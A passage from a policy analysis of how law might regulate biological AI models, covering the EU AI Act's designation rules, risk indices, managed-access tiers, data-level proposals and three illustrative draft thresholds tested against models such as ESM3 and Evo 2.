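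### Generality and the research exemption

A defender of the guidelines can answer that the rules for general-purpose models were never meant for specialised tools. The European Commission explains that general-purpose models need their own rules because other companies build them into many kinds of products and have to understand what the models can do. A company that builds on a protein model at least knows which field the model is for. If generality within one field were enough, large weather or materials models might also come under the Act, and their developers would have to write copyright policies that would not improve biosecurity.

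Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) give some support to this answer in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. They argue that evaluators can test a task-specific system against a clear objective, within known limits, and reproduce the result, while general-purpose models have no such objective. They also consider compute a poor proxy for many harms and would rather regulate what people use AI for. A legislator who agreed would write a rule about biological design and leave the definition of a general-purpose model unchanged.

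However, ESM3 is a borderline case under Wang and colleagues' own definition. They describe a general-purpose system as one trained by self-supervision, usually with billions of parameters, and for no specific task beyond what that training requires. ESM3 learned by filling in hidden parts of proteins, which is close to how language models learn. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some systems trained this way still serve specific tasks.

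Critics also fear that wider rules would hold back useful research. Hopkins replies that only the most powerful models would face the strictest duties, and that the Act exempts research. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A developer puts a model on the market by supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. Hopkins says the largest version of ESM3 does not qualify for the exemption.

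The exemption makes her proposals easier to accept, but it also limits what they would achieve. Universities produce most biological models, and a non-profit institute that publishes a model purely for science might have no obligations under the Act. Once the model's weights are public, though, people can misuse them as easily as those of a commercial model.

### Designation as a named entry

Designating a model is the closest the Act comes to naming a single substance, as the Seveso annex does. According to *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the Commission can decide that a general-purpose model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of the most advanced models. It must take account of the criteria in Annex XIII. According to Hopkins, these include the model's size, the quality of its training data,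 and the type of its inputs and outputs, for which the annex gives biological sequences as an example.

Qureshi and colleagues take this example as a sign that the legislature had biological risks in mind. It probably did, but the annex applies only to models that already qualify as general-purpose. The drafters may have thought that some sequence models would meet that test, or they may have been thinking of chatbots that can also process DNA sequences.

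The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. European Union rules for the panel require at least a simple majority for an alert because of its possible consequences for the provider. The provider's extra duties begin when the Commission informs it of the designation. The European Commission's *Article 52* allows the provider to request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

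The provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations may also argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The European Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason, because it considers that the risk still exists and that the provider must keep managing it. Seveso tiers likewise do not depend on how careful an operator is. The Act can make the rules stricter or more lenient for an individual model, much as Seveso entries do for an individual substance.

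However, a designation is narrower than a chemical entry. The entry for chlorine applies to every site that holds it, while a designation applies to one provider's model and not to a rival's near-copy. An entry can also extend the law to a substance that no category covers, as the entry for nickel powders does. The Commission cannot use designation to extend the Act in this way, because it can designate only general-purpose models.

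The Commission would have to defend two disputed findings about ESM3. The first is that it counts as a general-purpose model, which requires a broad reading of the definition. The second is that its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, which depends on the models it is compared with. ESM3 was an advanced model for designing proteins when it appeared, but it cannot do most of what a leading chatbot does. The Commission expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise as models improve, so it may become harder for an older protein model to meet unless the comparison is with other protein models.

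The evidence of danger is also weak. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They base this on the model's documentation and their own opinion, without experiments, and acknowledge that the result is subjective. This evidence may justify asking the provider for tests, but the provider could easily challenge a designation based on it.

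### What the EU has done since

As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not designated any biological model as having systemic risk, and the scientific panel has not issued an alert about one. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection, so a designation would normally become public. Qureshi and colleagues concluded in May 2026 that the Act did not appear to meaningfully regulate ESM3.

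The Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. Even if the Commission decided that the Act covers ESM3, its provider could probably claim this extra time.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not seem to have changed, since their download page lists only the version of July 2025. The Commission could revise them without involving any other institution. Qureshi and colleagues suggest removing the language requirement, adding an exception to it, or adding a test for models that perform many distinct tasks within one field. They would combine this with designating ESM3, which they see as the easiest short-term remedy.

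The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The Commission's online edition marks no changes to Articles 51 and 52, so the order of the tests is the same. The amendment did ban some other AI systems based on what they produce, regardless of training compute or whether a model is general-purpose. The ban covers systems intended to generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also covers other systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material if they lack adequate safeguards.

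Lawmakers could take a similar route for biology. Qureshi and colleagues propose amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate any model that meets the criteria in Annex XIII, general-purpose or not. This would close the gap most directly, but they warn that it would take a long time. The Commission can already change the 10^25 threshold and the annex's criteria by itself, through delegated acts. Even if that power allows a lower compute threshold for biological models, the threshold would apply only to those that count as general-purpose.

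The Commission proposed a separate law, the European Biotech Act, in 2025. Qureshi and colleagues describe it as being at an early stage and say it could require risk assessments for biological AI tools, which suggests that they found no such requirement in the proposal. A second Biotech Act is further off. The think tank CFG's *EU Biotech Act II call for evidence submission* asks for public funding of shared industrial capabilities.

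The EU could also use its export controls, which cover some biotechnology items with both civilian and military uses but not the weights of biological models. Listing the weights would give biological models a named entry whether or not they are general-purpose. But it would control only exports from the EU, so it would do little about misuse inside the Union.

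## Capability and training data as grounds for an entry

Any law that gives biological models their own entry has to specify which models belong in it. Training compute is easy to count but a poor guide to what models from different families can do. A legislator could instead use a model's capabilities or its training data. Researchers have developed proposals of both kinds since 2025, but mainly to guide developers, funders and testers, so a legal entry would need firmer definitions.

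Four questions help to judge each ground. Can the developer know before training whether the entry will cover a model? Can an outsider check whether it does? How many harmless models does the entry cover? How quickly does the entry become outdated?

### Capabilities of concern

Biologists separated dangerous research from harmless research long before AI models existed. US policy calls life-science work "dual-use research of concern" if someone could directly misapply it to threaten public health on a large scale. The 2024 version gives the highest priority to experiments that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic, whichever pathogen the researchers start from.

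*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) builds on these rules. For each category of risky research, it gives an example of an AI capability that could lead to the same result. For example, an experiment that makes a virus spread more easily corresponds to a model that can predict or design more transmissible variants. A capability of concern is something a model can do that could materially help someone cause large-scale biological harm. The argument is that biological models exist largely to speed up or replace laboratory work, so if an experiment needs oversight because of what it could produce, a model that makes the same result cheaper and quicker to reach probably does too.

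Most of these capabilities were prospects in 2025. Researchers had fully demonstrated only one of the examples, the design of viral variants that evade immunity. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, still knew of no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen and a laboratory had confirmed that it worked.

Pannu and colleagues want testers to prioritize capabilities that could lead to pandemics. This narrows the set of capabilities to test first, much as the EU's working group on carcinogens narrowed its set of substances by looking for evidence of harm from a single exposure. A toxin can kill many people, but it does not spread from one victim to the next, so tools for designing toxic molecules, such as the drug-finding system that researchers ran in reverse, would be tested later.

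Pannu and colleagues advise against building the tests around a list of named pathogens, although biosecurity rules have often worked that way. Engineers can now move traits between organisms, so an organism that isn't on the list can have dangerous properties. A list can also make people less watchful for anything not on it. They would keep lists for controlling access to whole organisms, for example through export controls, where a clear line is useful. In the Seveso Directive's terms, they want AI models covered by hazard categories rather than named entries.

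A hazard category needs a test, however, and the comparison with chemicals is weaker here. Suppliers can put a poison in the right category because laboratories agree on how to measure a lethal dose, but there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI model can design a more transmissible virus. Pannu and colleagues concede that the capabilities they describe are generic, and that someone still has to turn them into standard tests with thresholds and consequences set in advance.

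The tests would have to differ between kinds of model. A bank of written questions works for a chatbot but not for a model that only processes DNA. The developers of Evo 2 adapted the ProteinGym benchmark to compare the model's predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. Models that generate new sequences are harder to test, because someone has to make the design to find out whether it works. Making a dangerous design to test a model would create the danger that the test is meant to prevent.

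For this reason the US government has asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, which measure the same skill on harmless material. However, a proxy test on bacterial proteins would have overstated Evo 2's potential for misuse, because the model did well on bacterial and human proteins but failed on proteins from viruses that infect humans.

### The Global Risk Index

In September 2025, RAND Europe (part of the research organisation RAND) and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (a British think tank) published their Global Risk Index, an attempt to rate existing tools by their potential for misuse. Zakaria (2026) explains their method in a set of seminar slides, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*.

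The team first defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, genome design, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. It then found 1,131 tools: 890 in the scientific literature, 196 through experts' suggestions and 45 through a targeted search. (Chan and colleagues give the total as 1,107.) The team shortlisted 367 that might have capabilities at the frontier of the field, and chose 57 of these for detailed assessment to cover a variety of tasks, designs and capabilities relevant to misuse.

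RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* assessed 57 tools on what each could contribute to misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could get it. It combined the results into one score for each tool, and rated 13 tools red and 15 amber.

| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 | What the assessors advised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 13 | 23% | Action |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Considering action case by case |
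| Neither | 29 | 51% | No immediate action |

Several of the red tools can predict mutations that may help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. If the share of red tools were the same among the 367 shortlisted tools as among the 57 the team picked, about 84 would be red. But the team picked the 57 for variety rather than at random, so the true number could be well above or below that.

Chan and colleagues report that 61.5% of the tools the Index rated as potentially dangerous were fully open source, which matches 8 of the 13 red tools. Across all 57 tools, they found no correlation between a tool's capabilities for misuse and its accessibility. Developers apparently did not restrict access to riskier tools more than to others.

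If a legislator copied the single score, a developer might get a tool out of the red group by taking down the download link, because availability counts towards the score. That would be a useful incentive to restrict access, but a leaked copy of the tool would be just as capable. Seveso puts operators with the same stock in the same tier, however careful they are. A legal entry that followed Seveso would use only the capability part of the score and treat restricted access as one of the duties.

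### Why the rated tools have no public names

Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the Index does not disclose which 57 tools its team assessed. The likely reason is that a public ranking would show attackers which tools to download. Most of the red tools are open source, so nobody could withdraw them once the ranking was published. Chemical law rarely has this difficulty. Phosgene, for example, is already widely known to be deadly, and someone who sees it named in a law must still make or obtain it.

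A legal list could hardly be secret, because people have to be able to find out whether a law applies to them. For an open tool, those people include every laboratory that hosts a copy or builds on it. A regulator could inform the original developers privately, but about one in five of the models in Epoch AI's 2026 census started from an existing model, and the developers of those models could not find out whether they had built on a listed one. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct, because other scientists could not point out that the assessors had rated a harmless tool red.

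A legislator could avoid the problem by describing a kind of model instead of naming tools. An entry for models that predict how a pandemic virus could evade immunity would reveal little, since RAND has already published that description of several red tools. But each developer would then have to decide whether a model fits the description, which again requires a test in borderline cases.

### An observatory and a second scoring method

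RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static and is now developing a Risk Index Observatory to keep its ratings up to date. It plans to use software to search the web for new tools and a specialised language model to read their technical descriptions and sort them. Experts would then review the ones that look most important. The public would see summaries and charts, while trusted government users would get the detailed assessments. The Index made the same compromise by making the names available to governments but not to everyone else.

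The observatory will also offer a calculator in which developers enter a model's characteristics and their release plans to get a risk estimate and suggested voluntary safeguards. RAND says the result will not be a safety certificate. A legal test would have to go further, because a developer with a low score would want to know whether the regulator will accept it.

In February 2026, RAND published a separate method for scoring the risk of using AI to change certain capabilities of viruses. Society Speaks' *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Biological Design* (2026) describes the method briefly.

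Under any scoring method, assessors would have to revise their ratings as general-purpose models make biological tools easier for non-specialists to use, because this can raise a tool's risk even if the tool itself has not changed.

### NTI's risk levels and managed access

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), from the non-profit NTI, proposes a way to act on such ratings. It sorts tools into four risk levels and matches each level with checks on the people who want to use the tools. It distinguishes between giving someone the full model and giving them access through an API, which lets them send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers.

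| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Large general model of protein or DNA sequences, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Users who also have a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
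| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new laboratory data on how variants behave | Users with a specific project that needs the tool | Users who also have a reason |

For level 2, the developer might check an institutional email address. For level 3, it would verify the user's identity more thoroughly, perhaps by video call, and look for evidence of scientific work such as publications. A user who wants the full version of a level 4 model would also have to document the project. The checks are looser for an API because the developer can watch for unusual requests and maintain safeguards, whereas anyone who has the full model can remove the safeguards.

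The level 2 example closely resembles ESM3 and Evo 2, two of the few models above the biological threshold of 10^23 operations. ESM3's developers have made some of the proteins it designed in the laboratory, which might move it up a level. Still, Carter and Butchello's examples suggest that the largest biological models are not the most worrying ones, since their level 3 example covers a single kind of virus and could plausibly be a small model.

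Managed access is a duty, not a ground for an entry. The risk level is the ground, and Carter and Butchello admit that no established practice exists for assigning it. They recommend that a developer work with people who understand how weapons programmes succeed or fail, but note that many developers have no access to such people or money to pay for their help. As a substitute, they list misuse scenarios for each kind of tool and three factors that may raise the level:

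- the developer trained or validated the model on new experimental data
- the model can produce working designs that differ greatly from anything in nature
- the model works across a wide range of organisms

NTI has since said it will define the tiers more clearly. Jaime Yassif, who works on biosecurity there, wrote that it would also help to develop a platform to demonstrate managed access in practice.

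Universities make most biological models, and they may have little reason to adopt the scheme voluntarily. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by an academic at the University of Virginia, argues that promotion committees reward open code and open weights and would see little merit in a restricted release. Running a hosted service also costs money long after the grant has ended. A legal duty to adopt the scheme would answer the objection about promotion, but universities would still need to fund the hosting.

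Checks for legitimacy also raise a fairness problem because they tend to favour people at rich, established institutions, so Carter and Butchello want flexible criteria. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) favours relying on research institutions, because they already vet their staff and most designs are useless without a laboratory to test them in. This would spare developers much of the vetting, but it would make access harder for the independent and less well-connected researchers Carter and Butchello are worried about.

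### Biosecurity Data Levels

Other proposals start with training data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels by what a model could learn from them.

| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed control on access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None required |
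| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus | Managed access, with logs |
| 2 | Traits such as host range in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited users |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility and immune evasion in virus families likely to infect humans | Approval for each use |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural forms | Screening in advance |

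The name recalls the biosafety levels of laboratories, but the two scales are unrelated. Data from a high-security laboratory can be at level 0.

Functional data generally rank higher than plain sequences. A sequence shows how a virus is built, while functional data record what it does, such as how strongly a variant binds to human cells. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that models cannot easily predict function from sequence because living systems are too complicated and noisy. They acknowledge that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive, and that the levels would need revision if models generalised well from such data.

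At levels 3 and 4, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a term from health research. They would send their code to the data instead of downloading the data, and take away only results that have passed a check. They could not take away the weights of a model trained there on high-hazard data. This would require secure computers large enough for AI training, which are expensive, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund them.

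They also propose an independent Pathogen Data Board with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The lead scientist on a project would classify the data before collecting any. A committee would review the decision within a guaranteed time, and scientists could appeal. The rules would apply to private companies as well as to researchers with government grants, whereas many earlier US research rules covered only grant holders.

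The Board would define the covered data by virus family, by the characteristics an experiment measures and by quantity. This resembles an entry in the Seveso annex, which can give a substance, its physical form and a tonnage. Nobody has yet proposed the quantities of data. Defining data by virus family also brings back a list of names, which Pannu and colleagues reject for testing models. The two positions are compatible because Pannu and colleagues accept lists for controlling access to physical organisms, and a dataset also has a holder who can decide who gets it.

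*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, presented the same levels. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. However, the researchers behind the two papers write only that the 100 backed a call for controls to prevent harmful uses of AI, which is not an endorsement of these five levels. They connect the call with the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering.

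Both papers are mainly about access to new data, but Bloomfield and colleagues would also put some conditions on models trained inside a trusted research environment. Besides the ban on taking out the weights of models trained on high-hazard data, these could include safety tests before a model leaves the environment and safeguards once it is in use. The conditions would not cover a model trained on similar data elsewhere. A legislator could extend the levels to such models, for example with an entry for any model trained on data at level 3 or above.

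### Does withholding data lower capability?

A data-based entry makes sense only if leaving certain data out of a model's training makes the model less capable of harm. The best evidence comes from two models whose developers left out viral data as a precaution.

Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data, and its predictions about mutations in the proteins of human viruses then did not correlate with laboratory results. *The time window before biological AI spreads* adds that the exclusion also made the model worse at its basic training task, predicting the next letter, on the genetic sequences of such viruses. ESM3's developers left out viral proteins, and Bloomfield and colleagues report that its scores on virus-related benchmarks were noticeably lower as a result.

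Evo 2's developers kept viruses that infect bacteria in its training data, which makes these viruses a useful contrast. Chan and colleagues report that researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for such viruses, and that 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. The comparison is loose, because designing a genome is a different task from predicting the effect of a mutation, but it fits the idea that these models are good at the kinds of virus they were trained on.

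The Evo 2 result on proteins is limited evidence because it compares one model's performance across groups of organisms, and viral proteins might be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to the training data. A cleaner experiment would compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained on the viral data, and repeat this for each level of data. Bloomfield and colleagues call their evidence early and ask for systematic tests of this kind. Both cases also concern plain sequences, which are mostly level 1 data, so they do not test the claim that functional data matter most, on which levels 3 and 4 depend.

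*Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that some experts doubt that excluding data from training would do much to limit dangerous capabilities, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. Later training on the kind of data that developers left out can also undo the exclusion.

### What a developer can know before training

Training data are the strongest ground for an entry on this question, because a developer has to choose them before training starts. Under the proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues, someone would have classified the data even earlier, before the experiment that produced them. *From capability uplift to capability governance* reports that the US National Academies treat the availability of data as a leading indicator of what AI will be able to do. The main uncertainty is whether the developer will add more data later.

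A developer can only estimate a model's capabilities in advance. The estimate may be good enough for a specialised model, since a team that sets out to predict immune evasion in human viruses knows what it is building. Of Carter and Butchello's three factors, the use of new experimental data is known at the start, and the range of organisms is at least part of the plan. The developer can't know whether the model's unusual designs work until someone makes them. The capabilities of a general model are even harder to estimate, because its developer may not have a particular use in mind.

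Pannu and colleagues want developers to evaluate models before release. That may be soon enough for a duty to restrict access, but it is too late for a duty to protect the training run against theft, because the model has already been trained by then. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on that protection, among other things.

### What an outsider can check

Capability is easier to check than training data when a model is open, because anyone with enough computing power can download the model and run a benchmark. Most of the red tools in the Index could be checked this way. For a closed model, the regulator needs the developer's cooperation. In either case, the developer can dispute the result as long as there is no standard test. Some companies also keep the content of their biosecurity tests secret, because the questions could help an attacker. Pannu and colleagues suggest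 a secure system through which developers could share these tests with one another and with governments, but the public still could not judge them.

Training data are harder to inspect once a model is finished. A regulator must either take the developer's word for what went into it or demand to see the dataset. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders cannot easily judge what a model might gain from private or state-controlled data. Testing can sometimes expose a false statement. If a developer claims to have excluded data on human viruses but the model predicts their mutations well, the regulator has reason to check the claim.

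Controlled access would make checking much easier. If researchers could use level 3 data only inside a trusted research environment, its operator would have a record of everyone who trained a model on the data. That record would be about as good as a cloud provider's record of computing time. But this would work only for new data, since no one keeps a log of who has copied the viral sequences that are already public.

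### How many harmless models each ground catches

The Index suggests that an entry based on capability could be narrow. The assessors saw no immediate need for action on 29 of the 57 tools they examined in detail, even though all 57 came from the leading edge of the field. They had already set aside 764 of the 1,131 tools they found before the detailed work began. The biological threshold, by comparison, covered Evo 2 regardless of its failure on human viruses. An entry based on capability takes effort, however, because somebody has to assess each model, and the team examined in detail only 5% of the tools it found.

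Even a precise entry would cover some models built for good purposes. Carter and Butchello give the example of tools that help vaccine developers understand how deadly an emerging virus is or how readily it spreads. Someone could use the same tools to design a more harmful variant. An entry should probably include these models because of that capability, but set duties that vaccine developers can meet.

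The number of models that an entry based on training data would catch depends heavily on the data level. General protein databases contain viral proteins, which is why the developers of ESM3 had to filter them out. An entry for every model trained on level 1 data, old or new, would therefore catch large numbers of ordinary protein models. At least 93 of the models in Epoch AI's 2026 census used the protein database UniProt. The entry would cover any of these whose developers did not remove the viral proteins, including models for designing industrial enzymes. At levels 3 and 4, it would catch far fewer models, and most of those would have some connection to the dangerous traits of viruses.

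One advantage of a data-based entry is that developers can stay outside it by leaving out data their models don't need. For example, a team working on enzymes would lose little by removing viral proteins from its training data. To stay below a compute threshold, the same team would have to train a smaller model.

All the data at levels 1 to 4 concern viruses, so a model for designing toxins or one trained on data about dangerous bacteria would be at level 0. A legislator worried about either would need to extend the levels or add a separate entry.

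### How fast each ground ages

A description of a dangerous capability can stay relevant for a long time. Easier transmission of pathogens was a concern in laboratory research well before biological models existed, and it will remain one whichever kind of model comes next. Ratings of individual tools, however, go out of date quickly. Zakaria reports that most of the 57 leading tools were less than 18 months old when the team studied them, and Chan and colleagues note that almost as many tools appeared in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. A legal list of tools reviewed every five years, as EPA's list of chemicals is, would miss most of the field by its first review.

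A model's rating can also change after its release. In Carter and Butchello's scheme, a general DNA model is at level 2 partly because nobody has validated its designs. If another team makes some of the designs and they work, the model may belong at a higher level, even though its weights haven't changed and thousands of people may already have copies.

Data levels should go out of date more slowly than ratings, because a dataset on immune evasion will contain the same information in five years. But how much a model needs that information may change. If future models can infer a virus's behaviour from its sequence, restricting functional data will achieve less, and the entry will not cover models that have the capability without being trained on the data. This is one reason Bloomfield and colleagues want the Board to revisit the rules regularly.

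Restricting data is harder during an outbreak. The World Health Organization considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics, as *Responsible AI in biotechnology* notes. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. But nobody can recall high-risk data once they are on the open web, as Axios points out. If a government restored the restrictions after the outbreak, developers would already have the data on a virus known to spread among people.

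## Whether AI needs named entries, tested on three drafts

A compute threshold written for chatbots is too high to cover biological models. Epoch AI puts the largest biological training runs at about a hundredth of the compute of leading general-purpose models, and most biological tools are far smaller. A named entry lets a government lower the threshold for biological models alone. Lowering it for every model would also cover a great many ordinary language models.

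Chatbots and design tools also create different dangers, which makes it harder to write a single rule for both, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). The paper summarizes a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts in Washington.

Opponents of entries can answer that this evidence against compute thresholds doesn't show that an entry would work. The biological entry in Executive Order 14110 also missed nearly all the small tools. Wang and colleagues would instead strengthen controls on the steps an attacker cannot skip, such as obtaining biological materials. Halstead wants governments to make DNA suppliers screen every order, but he adds that design tools may one day produce dangerous sequences that resemble no known pathogen, so screening would have to improve along with the tools. A government that relies on screening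 therefore still needs to know what the tools can do, and developers' reports are one way to find out.

The other main argument for a written entry is certainty. In comments on a draft California report, LawAI, a legal research institute, said a threshold should be clear, measurable, verifiable and correlated with the risk. It thinks compute currently meets these criteria best.

A clear line is also easier to avoid. Wang and colleagues give the example of the EU's law on genetically modified crops, which covers crops altered with recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, a method that may be at least as risky. Developers of biological models could similarly change their training data mix to avoid an entry, and vague wording like the order's undefined "primarily" would not stop them.

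### Objections to an entry

Universities make most biological models, and few research groups have staff to deal with regulators. Of the 865 models with known developers in Epoch AI's 2026 census, 29% involved organisations from more than one country. Halstead warns that developers might move to avoid regulation.

How serious this is depends on what the entry requires. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes a government register to which developers would mostly submit information they already have. They would register a model before releasing it to the public, and related versions could share one record. The proposal includes no licence or mandatory safety standard. A university group could probably meet these requirements, but it would find it much harder to guard a model's weights against a foreign intelligence service.

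Another objection is that entries go out of date. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the EU was relying on a compute threshold from 2023 that tens of models were expected to pass within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. LawAI accepts that any threshold will become obsolete and wants laws to make updating quick and easy.

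Making a rule easy to update may not be enough, since the US Commerce Department could have replaced the 10^23 threshold and never did. An entry that expires unless the regulator renews it would force a decision, but a useful rule could lapse because the regulator was busy.

General-purpose models may also overtake specialised ones, which would leave an entry for biological models covering outdated tools. AI companies are preparing for more capable general models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are all expanding their tests for biological risks, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told the newspaper that he expected biology to have its own version of the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model, whose hacking abilities caused concern earlier in the year. NTI found that specialised tools were still ahead in spring 2026,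 but this does little to test his forecast because NTI seems to have compared them with large biological models, not chatbots.

Even if chatbots do catch up, small tools will still be less likely to have safeguards. Epoch AI found safeguards on 95% of the leading language models in its census but on only 1.4% of the other biological models. If a chatbot refuses to help someone, that person could still download a specialised tool.

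### The case that present tools are not dangerous

The most basic objection is that there may be little to regulate yet. Peppin and colleagues reviewed the published research and concluded that current language models and biological tools do not pose an immediate risk. They knew of no case of someone misusing a biological tool to cause real harm. They also note that the tools can be unreliable. AlphaFold's predicted structures, for example, were less useful than experimentally determined ones in a common method of drug design, and the model can't account for temperature or acidity. An attacker with a good design would still need laboratory skills, equipment and materials. The US National Academies similarly found in a 2025 report that the available tools could not design a new virus from scratch.

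Researchers have since used Evo models to design working viruses that infect bacteria. This weakens the claim that such design is out of reach, but it doesn't show that anyone could do the same with a human virus. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* points out that a digital sequence is still several steps from a biological threat.

*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, written by a bioengineering researcher for War on the Rocks, takes a middle position. It argues that AI tools already beat experts at some design tasks and can help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, but cannot invent new viruses from nothing or replace the supplies needed to make them. It therefore mainly emphasizes the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses.

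Reassuring evidence also goes out of date. Peppin and colleagues reviewed experiments on whether chatbots help people plan attacks, and those experiments used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. A participant at the Washington meeting complained that research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and tested models from 2022.

Peppin and colleagues do not dismiss future risk. They recommend paying attention to models built or trained for biology "rather than all general purpose AI models", which is roughly what a biological entry does. Their findings are a good argument against heavy duties on developers today, but a much weaker one against a light duty to report, especially if the reports would help answer the questions the researchers say remain open.

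### Three drafts

Whether an entry would work depends on its wording. The three drafts below are the author's illustrations. Draft A uses the executive order's criteria, and no government has proposed B or C in this form.

- Draft A covers a model trained using primarily biological sequence data and more than 10^23 operations.
- Draft B has the same wording, but the threshold is 10^21 operations.
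- Draft C covers a model trained on sequences or laboratory measurements of viruses that infect humans or other mammals, if the model can predict or design changes that would make such a virus spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity. It has no compute threshold.

For drafts A and B, "primarily" means more than half of the tokens processed in training, which the order never specified.

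Six of the seven test cases are familiar models or kinds of model. The seventh is an invented model of the kind Epoch AI calls pathogen property prediction. It has 100 million parameters, and its developer trained it on 10 billion tokens of sequences from human viruses to predict which variants will evade immunity. Training took 6 × 10^18 operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

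| Model | Draft A (10^23) | Draft B (10^21) | Draft C (data and function) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Caught | Caught | Undecided |
| ESM3, largest version | Probably caught | Probably caught | Undecided |
| Evo 2, larger version | Caught | Caught | Not caught |
| AlphaFold 3 | Probably not caught | Undecided | Undecided |
| Galactica | Probably not caught | Probably not caught | Undecided |
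| Small pathogen-property predictor | Not caught | Not caught | Caught |
| Frontier language model | Not caught | Not caught | Undecided |

"Undecided" means that public facts do not settle the question. The developer may well know the answer.

### What a lower number changes

Draft B's threshold is a hundred times lower than draft A's, but it doesn't clearly cover any more of the seven models. Galactica and the frontier language model were trained mostly on text, so neither draft would cover them at any compute threshold, though a frontier model might still be reportable under the general threshold. The small predictor used about 170 times less compute than draft B requires.

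Draft B's lower threshold clearly covers the smaller version of Evo 2, which is so close to 10^23 that an outsider cannot tell whether draft A covers it. However, the lower threshold raises a new question about AlphaFold 3. The model's compute is probably too low for draft A, so its training data hardly matter there, but it may be high enough for draft B. A regulator would then have to decide whether a model that learned from protein structures was trained primarily on sequences.

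Draft B mostly adds models that are not in the table, including ESM2-15B and Evo 1. One A100 chip at full speed could perform 10^21 operations in a little over five weeks. That would cost about $700 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, while Epoch AI's less optimistic estimate for large runs implies several thousand dollars. Many university groups could afford either amount. Draft B would therefore cover many more academic developers but still miss the only tool in the table built to predict a dangerous trait.

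Draft B might reach such tools in one way, by counting the compute that went into the model they were built on. Suppose the predictor's developer had started from ESM2-15B instead of training a model from scratch. The predictor would then inherit at least 10^22 operations, and draft B would cover it. But draft B would also cover every harmless model built on ESM2-15B, including one for designing industrial enzymes. If inherited compute did not count, a developer could start from a powerful model, add a little training and report nothing. The executive order did not say which rule applied.

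### What a description changes

Draft C covers the small predictor and leaves out Evo 2, whose developers removed the relevant viruses from its training data. On those two models, it does better than either compute threshold. It also seems fairly narrow. Of the 1,009 models whose training data Epoch AI could identify, 38, or just under 4%, were trained on GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. Draft C could cover more or fewer models than that, because some developers get viral sequences from other sources and some models trained on GISAID may lack the listed functions.

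The cost is that draft C leaves five of the seven undecided, and for different reasons.

xTrimoPGLM-100B and ESM3 are general protein models. General protein databases contain viral proteins, so both models may meet the condition on data. Epoch AI reports that the version of ESM3 with open weights had certain viral sequences filtered out, but it doesn't mention a filter for the largest version. Even with the training data settled, someone would have to test how well each model predicts the effects of changes to a human virus, and nobody has agreed on a pass mark.

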